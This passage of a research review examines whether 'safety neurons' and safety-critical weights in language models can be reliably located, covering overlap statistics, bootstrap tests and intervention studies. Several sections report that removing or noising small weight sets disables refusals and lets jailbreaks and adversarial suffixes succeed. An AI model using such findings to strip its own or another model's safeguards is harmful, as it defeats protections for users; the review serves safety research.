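| SafeNeuron | 66 | 0.12–0.28 |

SNIP and Wanda tend to select more of the same weights for datasets on related subjects. The evidence is weak because the ten pairs come from only five datasets, each appearing in four pairs, so they are not independent observations. The reported p-values, about 0.01 for Wanda and 0.03 to 0.13 for SNIP, match those from the standard test for independent pairs, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. All eight Wanda comparisons, four each with the 7B and 13B models, point in the same direction, but they use the same five datasets.

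SafeNeuron's weak correlation may come from its selection rule rather than from a better ability to find general safety neurons. The rule selects a neuron only if it ranks highly on every harmful query in the dataset, which favors neurons that are active whatever the subject. Many of those will also be active on harmless text. This would explain why SafeNeuron's selections depend little on the type of harm, yet lose so much of their overlap when the utility neurons are removed.

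### Sets for different languages overlap less

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who invented SafeNeuron, found that safety neurons differed greatly between languages. They identified the neurons separately with English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese prompts. Typically, less than 30% of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons for another.

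That share is a different measure from IoU; for two sets of equal size, a share of 30% corresponds to an IoU of 0.18. It can still be compared directly with the results for the English datasets, because any two sets overlap at least as much as all ten do. On the three models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the ten-way IoU was at least 0.57, so the sets from any two of those datasets must share at least 57% of their neurons. The comparison is approximate because Zhao and colleagues define their cut-off as a fixed effect size, while Li, Su and colleagues used a fixed number of neurons per matrix. But changing the language seems to alter the set of neurons much more than changing the English dataset does.

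Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety does not transfer between languages, but Zhang and colleagues disagree. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found neurons that count as safety neurons both in English and in another language, such as Thai, Bengali or Nepali. These made up less than 0.3% of the total. Silencing them raised the attack success rate in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while silencing the same number of random neurons raised it by at most 1.4 points.

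They describe the effect of silencing only the neurons shared with English as comparable to that of silencing all of a language's safety neurons, but their numbers don't support this. Silencing all of them raised the attack success rate by an average of 26 to 37 points, although that average also includes English. The shared neurons therefore account for perhaps a sixth to a third of the effect. That shows that several languages share some of the safety mechanism, and it is consistent with an overlap of less than 30%.

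*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons in a Qwen model overlap moderately across languages and between text and image risks. Languages shared more of these neurons when the danger was in the text than when it was in the image. They differed most in layers 25 to 35.

One response to unstable sets is to keep only the neurons that recur. The method in *One Anchor for All* (2026) keeps neurons that respond to both text and image risks and are also shared across languages, with English as the reference. Training only those neurons on English safety data also improved safety in other languages. Keeping only neurons that recur across datasets could work similarly, provided the datasets really differ. This would not remove neurons that recur because they matter for everything, so the subtraction would still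 be necessary. *Tripwire* (2026) criticizes a related method, which selects neurons by training a classifier on their activations, for not limiting the share of false selections and not separating safety neurons from generally important ones.

### Whether the sets need to match

Two different sets of weights can both affect refusals. Zhao and colleagues found their safety neurons with one collection of harmful queries and tested the effect of silencing them on prompts from three others. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, silencing about 0.5% of neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy on two tests of general ability from 36.5% to 34.8%. Silencing random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6.0%. They detected refusals by keyword, so some of the increase may reflect changed wording, but a rise of that size is hard to dismiss. A set found with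 one dataset can evidently control behavior on others, even if those others would have produced a somewhat different set.

In a second example, Qi and colleagues used a different score to select 1% of the weights. Training only those weights for 100 steps cut the attack success rate of unsafe models by more than half. This is weaker evidence about where safety is located, because training can give weights a role in refusal they did not have before.

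Li, Su and colleagues say their results diagnose how consistent the methods are and do not refute what the methods have achieved in particular settings. They did not test whether their ten sets differ in their effect on refusals, and they leave the link between overlap and actual safety to future work.

If one dataset selects a and another selects b, the overlap is zero in both toy functions, but each set passes a removal test only in the serial pair, f = ab. So two sets of weights that overlap little but each destroy refusals when removed resemble the serial pair more than the redundant one.

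When protecting weights, low overlap between datasets is harmless for the redundant pair but leaves a necessary weight exposed in the serial pair. With the redundant pair, keeping a at 1 guarantees full refusal whatever happens to b, so it doesn't matter which weight the dataset selected. With the serial pair, keeping a at 1 leaves refusal equal to b, so if b falls from 1 to 0.3, refusal does too.

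IoU also counts a weight ranked just below the cut-off the same as one at the bottom of the list. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a safety region might not have a precise boundary, and they acknowledge that IoU is a narrow measure. Comparing the full rankings would show whether datasets disagree about borderline weights or about the highest-scoring ones. The nine samples from a single source also disagreed, so some of the disagreement between datasets must come from the limited number of prompts, not from differences in subject.

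Their scope is also limited, since the datasets are public and mostly English, the largest model has 13 billion weights, and the analysis covers weights but not activations. A fairly simple experiment would do more to settle what low overlap means. Researchers could find a safety-critical set of weights with each of two unrelated datasets, remove each set in turn, and measure refusals on both datasets' prompts. If removing each set reduced refusals equally on both, the differences between the sets would matter little for explaining refusal. If removing each set reduced refusals more on its own dataset's prompts, the model would have partly separate weights for different kinds of harm, and a set found with one dataset would miss some of those weights.

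## Noise from individual prompts, random seeds and analysis choices

A new sample of prompts can change which weights score highest, even when the subject stays the same. Each weight's score is an average over a limited number of prompts, and a weight may matter a great deal on some prompts and not at all on others.

Suppose weight A scores 10 on a tenth of all prompts and 0 on the rest, while weight B scores 0.9 on every prompt. Over all possible prompts, A averages 1 and B averages 0.9, so A should rank higher. In a sample of 128 prompts, A ranks higher only if it scores 10 on at least 12 of them, and the expected number is 12.8. By the binomial distribution, A scores 10 on 11 or fewer prompts in about 36% of samples, and B then ranks higher. If ten teams each drew their own 128 prompts and could include only one of the two weights in their safety-critical set, all ten would choose the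 same weight only about 1% of the time.

Adding prompts helps, but slowly. A's scores have a standard deviation of 3, so its average over n prompts has a standard error of 3/√n. For B to rank first only 2.5% of the time, the gap of 0.1 between the two averages must equal 1.96 standard errors, which requires

n = (1.96 × 3 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,460 prompts.

If the gap were half as large, the number would be four times as high.

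Controlling the mix of prompts can take much less compute. If A matters only on prompts about fraud, for example, a researcher could put exactly 13 fraud prompts in every sample of 128. A would then average 1.02 and rank above B every time. Using the median over prompts instead of the mean would also give a stable ranking, but with B above A, because A's median is 0.

### How much the noise changes the selection

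Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this kind of noise in circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They scored edges (the connections between a model's components) rather than single weights, and none of their tasks involved safety. The models had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something, make a verb agree with its subject, or complete a span of years with a later year.

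One study calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt by replacing the activation the edge carries with one from an altered prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. Since these effects are exact, the variation comes from the model's behavior and not from estimation error. When the study estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean.

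Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. With 128 prompts, the standard error is about 4% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 9% if the standard deviation equals the mean. For weight A, the standard error is 27% of the mean. Even a small error can still determine whether an edge near the cut-off is included in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the combined effect. They made 100 new datasets from each original one by drawing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each new dataset using EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the original and the altered prompt. The table gives the average IoU between pairs of the resulting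 circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received something | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall average is 0.56. These figures compare circuits in pairs, a more lenient measure than the ten-way IoU used for the safety datasets.

The lowest figures may exaggerate the problem. On the first task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, so they were poor explanations of its behavior. The instruction-tuned model's circuits for this task were also tiny, with 3 to 12 edges depending on the settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an IoU of only 0.75. GPT-2 small gives a fairer test, since its circuits for this task matched the model on 89% of prompts, but their IoU was still only 0.67.

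Circuits overlapped more when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they bootstrapped a dataset. The result for new datasets is surprising, because bootstrapping should change an average score about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. The circuits from new datasets also matched the full model more often, so the two tests probably differed in more than the choice of prompts.

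### Analysis choices

Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues analyzed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in seven ways, varying how they estimated an edge's effect, how they combined the estimates over prompts, and what they substituted for the edge's activation. On the year task, the most typical of the seven circuits had an IoU of between 0.09 and 0.57 with the others, with the lowest figure coming from the analysis that used the median. Yet six of the seven circuits each matched the full model on roughly 80% of prompts. The choice of method mattered less for verb agreement, where the IoU ranged from 0.53 to 0.96.

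The selections were still far from arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues used many combinations of settings to find 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most frequent edge was in 92% of the circuits, and 94 edges were in at least 30%.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a signal that distributes importance backward from layer to layer. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The choice of scoring method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks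 averaged 0.56.

Li and Subramani also tested how much the size of the unit matters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the top 10% of units and measured what share of these were also in the top 10% on at least half of all prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLPs but 3.9% for single neurons. Removing the few recurring neurons usually reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. But most neurons that mattered on one prompt did not matter on most others, as with weight A. Single weights are even smaller than neurons, so scoring them may well take more prompts than scoring attention heads.

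### Reducible noise and multiple answers

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) trace some avoidable noise to how EAP-IG combines slopes. It multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the two prompts. In their counterexample, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three stretches, and the slope of the output in those stretches is 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it ranks this edge above another whose true effect is 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the rise in the same stretch and gets 0.67.

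Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, using samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. However, CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behavior better than EAP-IG's.

Mixing sentence patterns, or templates, adds further variation. When Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, applying the circuit from one sentence to a sentence with another template pushed the model toward the wrong verb.

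Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Researchers could respond by computing separate safety scores for direct requests, role-play and other forms of harmful prompt. This would reduce noise in the same way as the fixed number of fraud prompts, and show whether different weights matter for each form.

More prompts and better estimates won't produce agreement if a task has several valid circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that, with every other edge set to zero, could identify who received something. They then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both answered every prompt correctly. They shared 96 edges, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two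 random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, an IoU of 1.9%.

Circuits also differed without the penalty. In 20 searches from random starting points, the average accuracy was 99.95%, but only 20 edges were in all 20 circuits, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. These shared edges were a very small part of each circuit. Yet when Chen, Jin and colleagues kept only the edges that many circuits had in common, accuracy stayed above 90% with as few as 11 edges.

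Searches that adjust a whole circuit at once from a random start can reach different solutions on identical prompts. A score such as SNIP involves no search, and its ranking becomes stable with enough prompts of the same kind. But a stable ranking may still not reveal alternative circuits, which can exist if the model has redundant parts.

### What a random seed changes

Researchers often report that a result is stable across seeds, the numbers used to start a random number generator. What this stability means depends on what the generator controls.

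If the seed only determines which prompts to use, the model stays the same and the uncertainty is the same kind as in the two-weight example. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two samples of prompts for Gemma-2-2B and compared the circuits found with each. Their IoU was 0.77 for toxic language and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It then turned each circuit into a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's activations to change its behavior. The vectors from the two samples were very similar and changed behavior by nearly the same amount, because each one averages over many parts of its circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more stable circuits for the distinction between animate and inanimate things, with an IoU of 0.8 to 1.0 across three seeds with different prompts.

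In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran instruction tuning and safety tuning on the same base model five times with different seeds. They scored each neuron by how much safety tuning changed its activations. Across the five runs, both the overlap of the safety neurons and the rank correlation exceeded 95%. This is direct evidence that a safety score can be stable across training seeds, but the conditions favored stability. The fine-tuning method, (IA)³, only multiplies activations by learned factors, so the underlying weights were the same in all five models. The researchers say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their safety neurons.

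When models are trained from scratch with different starting weights, the positions of their weights no longer correspond. Suppose hidden unit 1 of an MLP responds to harmful requests and hidden unit 2 responds to questions. Swapping the two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves every one of those weights without changing what the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. Training from a new random start doesn't favor either order, so two models could work identically and still have safety-critical sets that overlap no more than random ones. Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because all the runs start with their units in the same order.

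Comparisons between models trained from scratch have to match units by what they do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different starting weights. They compared attention patterns over 100 prompts and paired each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another model. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Even the 0.70 is somewhat inflated, because each head was paired with the best match among eight candidates. In the deeper layers, the heads without close matches also tended to be more important to the model than other heads in the same layer.

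There may not yet be a comparable test of safety scores across models trained from scratch. Evidence that identically trained models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks is a reason to expect their scores to differ.

### A repeatability test

A score can be repeatable without identifying weights that matter. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied pruning methods such as SNIP that remove weights before training. When they shuffled which weights survived within each layer, the networks still trained to about the same accuracy. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) found the same with several methods. Accuracy depended on how many weights were left in each layer, not on which ones.

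Weights in a trained model are not interchangeable in this way, but the shuffle is still a useful control. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a similar control when they copied activations from a safety-tuned model into the model before safety tuning. Copying the activations of the neurons they had identified as safety neurons made the answers safer, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

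A repeatability test for a safety score could combine that control with the bootstrap:

1. Sort the prompts by type of request and set aside some of each type for the final step.
2. Draw 100 bootstrap samples from the remaining prompts, with a fixed number of each type, and score the weights on each sample.
3. Select the top weights at several cut-offs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and calculate the average IoU between pairs of sets.
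4. Calculate the rank correlation between samples, and record each weight's selection frequency, the share of samples in which it makes the cut.
5. Remove several of the sets from the model, one at a time, and measure refusals and ordinary performance on the prompts set aside. Repeat this with the same number of random weights from each matrix.

The bootstrap needs little extra computation if the score is an average over prompts, because the researcher can save each weight's score on each prompt and then average different combinations of those scores. Saving 128 scores for each of seven billion weights would take nearly two terabytes at two bytes per score, but a random sample of a million weights is enough to estimate the overlap. If the method ranks weights within rows, the sample should consist of whole rows.

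An intersection over union (IoU) should be compared with the value expected by chance, which is higher for larger sets. For two random sets that each contain a share q of the weights, that value is about q/(2 − q), which rises from 0.005 when q is 1% to 0.11 when q is 20%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.8 share 89% of their members. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap test, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached an average of 0.8.

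The great majority of weights are never near the cut-off, and they largely determine the rank correlation over all weights. It is therefore worth calculating the correlation separately for the weights that enter at least one set.

Counting how often each weight is selected across repeated runs identifies the weights that are reliably in the set. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, kept only the components that it found with at least four of five seeds. In one model, 149 of the 180 attention heads found with any seed met this threshold, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a weight is selected. A weight that enters the set in 64% of samples has a 41% chance of passing a four-out-of-five rule. With 100 independent samples, its observed frequency would usually be within ten percentage points of 64%.

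Bootstrap samples all come from one dataset and share its gaps, so they are not fully independent. If the original 128 prompts happened to include only ten on which A matters, most bootstrap samples would rank B first. The bootstrap also can't reveal weights that matter only for kinds of harm missing from the dataset.

The removal step is necessary because overlap doesn't measure whether the selected parts produce the behavior. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's were better at reproducing the model's behavior. The removal step needs new prompts because the selected parts may fit peculiarities of the prompts used to select them. Li and Subramani, for instance, scored components on 1,000 prompts and tested removal on another 200.

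| Result of the test | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap keeps rising as the samples get larger | Too few prompts | Score more prompts |
| Overlap is high within each type of request but low between types | Different weights matter for different requests | Report a separate set for each type |
| Overlap is low, but the rankings of the top weights agree closely | Many weights lie near the cut-off | Report selection frequencies instead of one fixed set |
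| Sets differ, but removing each one has the same effect on new prompts | Several sets can disrupt the behavior | Don't present any one set as the location of safety |
| Overlap is high, but random weights from the same matrices do as much damage | The score finds important matrices, not important weights | Draw conclusions only about matrices |

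## Testing whether high-scoring weights are specific to safety

A repeatable score can still pick out the wrong weights. Every importance score is a prediction about what would happen if certain weights changed, so researchers can test it by changing them and observing how the model behaves. Even if the model then stops refusing harmful requests, those weights may not be specific to safety. Refusals can also disappear because the change was large, affected a sensitive layer, or left the model unable to write sentences.

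### Controls for an intervention test

Repeating the test on random weights shows whether any change of that size would do the same damage. A fair random set has the same number of weights in each layer as the selected set, with similar magnitudes. SNIP and Wanda tend to select large weights, and zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one. The layer also matters because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

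A utility measure shows whether the change also damaged the model's other abilities. It should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can appear safer by refusing too much. The harmful test prompts should differ from those used for scoring, and preferably come from another collection.

The choice of judge matters most when a model is damaged. A keyword judge counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, so a string of random characters counts as a success. Better judges assess whether the answer would help someone carry out the request.

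Few studies use all these controls. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, although they looked for the weights behind harmful answers rather than refusals.

| Study | Change to the model | Comparison sets | Utility measure | Harmful test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Remove weights | No random weights in the main test | Six multiple-choice tasks | 100 unused prompts from the scoring collection | Refusal keywords |
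| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Copy activations from a safety-tuned model | Random neurons, same number per layer | Prediction of Wikipedia text | Four other collections | Model trained to score safety |
| Qi and colleagues | Add noise to weights | Random weights, same number overall | None in the noise test | Two other collections | GPT-4o, counting only full compliance |
| Orgad and colleagues | Remove weights | Next-ranked weights, and random weights of matching magnitude | 17 benchmarks | Another collection | StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and useful a harmful answer is |

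### Removing weights that support refusal

Much of the later work builds on the removal tests of Wei and colleagues. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model refused less often, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer four. The model had lost everything the tasks measure, and a keyword judge would count its broken sentences as successful attacks, so this result alone is almost no evidence about safety.

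The picture changed when they left out the weights that also ranked highly for utility.

| Weights removed from Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate in ordinary use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.58 |
| Highest safety scores | Refusals lost completely | About 0.35 |
| Under 1%, utility weights excluded | 6–21% | 0.54–0.58 |
| 2–3%, utility weights excluded | 70–92% | 0.51–0.53 |

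The last two rows give the best results from a wide search over cut-offs, so they probably overstate the effect a little, but luck can't explain a rise of 70 points or more. The drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing alone would score 0.375. Measured from that level, the model lost between a quarter and a third of its ability on these tasks.

Removing under 1% of the weights had little effect in ordinary use but made the models vulnerable to attackers. One attack uses adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to a request to get around refusals. Llama-2-13B-Chat originally resisted all the suffixes in the test, but after the removal they succeeded 82% to 92% of the time.

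Wei and colleagues also removed directions, or combinations of weights, that were important for refusals and at right angles to the directions important for ordinary tasks. One such removal raised the attack success rate in ordinary use from 0% to 71%, while accuracy on the six tasks stayed at 0.58. This is better evidence of specificity than the single-weight result because accuracy did not fall.

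More than half of the model's 1,024 attention heads carried enough information for a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers consistently weakened refusals less than removing the selected weights did, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. A component can therefore carry information about harm without having much influence on whether the model refuses.

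Wei and colleagues did not test the removal of a random 2–3% of the weights for comparison. They used random sets only in a reverse test, where they removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened safety. Removing low-scoring weights barely affected accuracy and made the 7B model slightly more resistant to some attacks, but it made the 13B model less resistant when the scores were calculated with Wanda.

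### Removing weights that support harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied what lets a model write a harmful answer after an attacker has bypassed its refusals. They scored weights on harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three Llama and Qwen models. They kept the sign of each score so that they could select only weights that helped produce those answers, and they excluded weights important for ordinary tasks.

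Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under a range of jailbreaks. In the smallest model, which has eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, compared with well over 100 million in the larger removals from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of matching magnitude did not have the same effect.

Performance held up on most benchmarks and dropped most in instruction following. The models had become too cautious and refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. But over-refusal doesn't explain the whole result, because when the team also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

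The same procedure failed on factual knowledge, which it couldn't remove without damaging other abilities. This control is rare and valuable because it shows that the method doesn't find a separable set of weights for every behavior. The separation also depends on training. It was clearer in safety-tuned models than in their base versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, didn't show it once refusal was disabled.

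Orgad and colleagues also tested whether weights found with one kind of harm affect another. For example, they selected weights using malware requests, excluding requests that also involved privacy violations, and then tested the model on privacy violations. Removing the weights found with any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. The weight sets for different harms consistently overlapped with each other, but their overlap with the set for trivia questions was close to zero.

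### Restoring safety by copying activations

Removing a set of weights shows whether the behavior depends on them when the rest of the network is unchanged. The reverse experiment restores only those weights in a model that lacks the behavior, which shows whether they are sufficient to produce it. The toy functions give opposite results on the two tests.

| Test of weight a | Redundant pair, f = a + b − ab | Serial pair, f = ab |
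|---|---|---|
| Remove a while b = 1 | f stays at 1 | f falls from 1 to 0 |
| Restore a while b = 0 | f rises from 0 to 1 | f stays at 0 |

Used alone, a removal test can miss a weight that is able to sustain refusal by itself, and a restoration test can miss one that refusal requires.

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran a restoration test on two versions each of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, one with instruction tuning only and one with safety tuning as well. Before each new token, they ran the safety-tuned version on the text so far, copied the activations of selected neurons into the other version, and let that version choose the token. Copying the roughly 20,000 top-ranked neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-tuned model's performance. Copying random neurons had no effect, and the effect shrank quickly when they copied sets of 20,000 from further down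 the ranking.

The 90% figure seems to compare the safety scores directly, which overstates the neurons' effect. On one test collection, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety tuning and −13.6 after it, where lower is safer. Copying the neurons into the untuned version lowered its score to −12.6. That is 93% of −13.6, but it closes only 81% of the gap between the two versions. Calculated this way from the published scores, the neurons closed between 67% and 104% of the gap across three models and four collections. They account for most of the effect of safety tuning, even on prompts from new sources.

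The neurons that Chen, Wang and colleagues identified as important for safety are not clearly specific to it. They also tuned the models for helpfulness and found that about 15,000 of the most important neurons were the same for both purposes. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-tuned model into the safety-tuned one, its answers became more helpful and less safe in all three models. The same neurons apparently serve both purposes with different activation patterns. Neurons important for reasoning overlapped much less with the safety neurons. Their measure of general utility, how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, hardly changed, but it wouldn't detect this kind of loss in helpfulness.

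### Adding noise and training selected weights

Qi and colleagues report the broadest set of intervention results, using their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) score. Besides Llama-3-8B, they added noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in seven other models, including some with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a benchmark they hadn't used for scoring, rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. Adding noise to random weights raised it by at most 1.1 points.

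The scoring method makes these results more convincing because gibberish would lower the attack success rate. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the model fully carried out the harmful request, counted as a success. The affected models could therefore still write detailed answers, though without a utility measure nobody knows what else the noise damaged.

The random sets are a weaker control than they appear because they are drawn from the whole model. In conventional models, high ESI scores cluster in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. In Llama-3-8B, the value matrices together hold less than 2% of the weights, so the top 1% could include a large part of some of these matrices, while a random 1% of the model changes only about 1% of each. A comparison with random weights from the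 same matrices would test whether ESI can identify the important weights within a matrix or only which matrices are important.

Qi and colleagues then used the same score to decide which weights to train. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, 100 training steps on 1% of the weights had these effects on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests:

| Weights trained | Attack success rate |
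|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Random 1% | 55.6% |
| Top 1% by ESI | 19.1% |
| All | 17.6% |

It is hard to infer where a behavior is located from this kind of success. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, another small chat model. They used a standard method to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, and a simple edit to those heads made answers much more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads. When they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the selected heads lost their advantage, and random heads often did about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough to achieve this alone.

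The random 1% of weights in the ESI experiment may likewise have needed more than 100 steps. If so, the gap between 55.6% and 19.1% shows only which weights are quick to train for safety. Training the selected weights left scores for mathematics, general knowledge and coding nearly unchanged, but those tests would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

### Directions that serve useful and harmful learning

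The strongest evidence against a separate safety region concerns directions rather than single weights. The alignment update is a safety-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model. Several defenses assume that the main directions of this update encode safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models.

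They fine-tuned each aligned model once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers. From each change, they kept only the part along the main directions of the alignment update. For comparison, they separately kept the part along the same number of random directions. If the main directions were specific to safety, they should strengthen the learning of harmful answers but not of mathematics.

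The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions. Each cell gives the values for the aligned model, the main directions, the random directions and full fine-tuning, in that order. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.21, 0.16, 0.36 | 2.80, 3.29, 3.11, 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.53, 0.50, 0.61 | 1.55, 1.80, 1.66, 2.09 |
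| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.64, 0.63, 0.72 | 1.47, 1.71, 1.55, 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.74, 0.75, 0.81 | 1.30, 1.56, 1.44, 2.12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20, 0.24, 0.23, 0.30 | 1.74, 2.34, 1.91, 3.41 |

In four of the five models, the main directions amplified both kinds of learning. Main and random directions retained about the same share of the change, so the amount retained doesn't explain the amplification. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions are simply the ones in which a model's behavior changes most easily.

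The paper describes the amplification as equal, but its numbers don't quite support that. In Llama-2 7B, the main directions preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the main directions had an advantage over random ones only for harmfulness. The main directions may therefore have some special connection to safety in the larger models, but the separation is far from clean.

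In an experiment more directly relevant to defenses, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the change that lay along the main alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. When they compared the main directions of the different updates, the greatest overlap was never between the alignment and harmful updates, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes what alignment did. General knowledge and refusals of harmless prompts stayed stable in the two models where the team checked them, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the results.

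These findings are strong evidence against treating the main directions of a weight difference as a safety region, but they don't rule out a sparse set of safety weights. The projections treat every column of a weight matrix alike, so they can't isolate weights scattered across it. The study also didn't subtract the directions that matter for ordinary tasks, the step that Wei and colleagues' result depended on. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can strongly affect refusal in one model without belonging to a region that survives further training.

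Safety behavior might also depend on nonlinear structure. For example, if a weight pushes the model toward refusal when a second weight is high and toward compliance when the second is low, no fixed direction describes the first weight's role. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces and left nonlinear structure to later work.

### What a successful removal proves

A set of weights matters for refusal in a given model if removing it ends refusals on new prompts but otherwise leaves the model working normally, and removing matched random sets has no effect. This conclusion holds as long as the rest of the network stays the same. It is a causal finding, which an importance score cannot provide alone.

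The set of weights whose removal ends refusals may not be the only one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful change at a suggested location doesn't show that the location was necessary for the effect or the best place to intervene. For example, Wang and Veitch found five interchangeable heads, although they were editing to produce a behavior, not to remove one. The equivalent check for removal is to look for other sets of the same size, with as little overlap as possible, that also end refusals.

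The set of high-scoring weights is also incomplete. Orgad and colleagues say their weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. A harmful answer also depends on grammar, knowledge and much else, which subtracting the utility weights deliberately excludes. This incompleteness matters in practice, because fine-tuning could still undo refusals when Wei and colleagues froze their safety weights.

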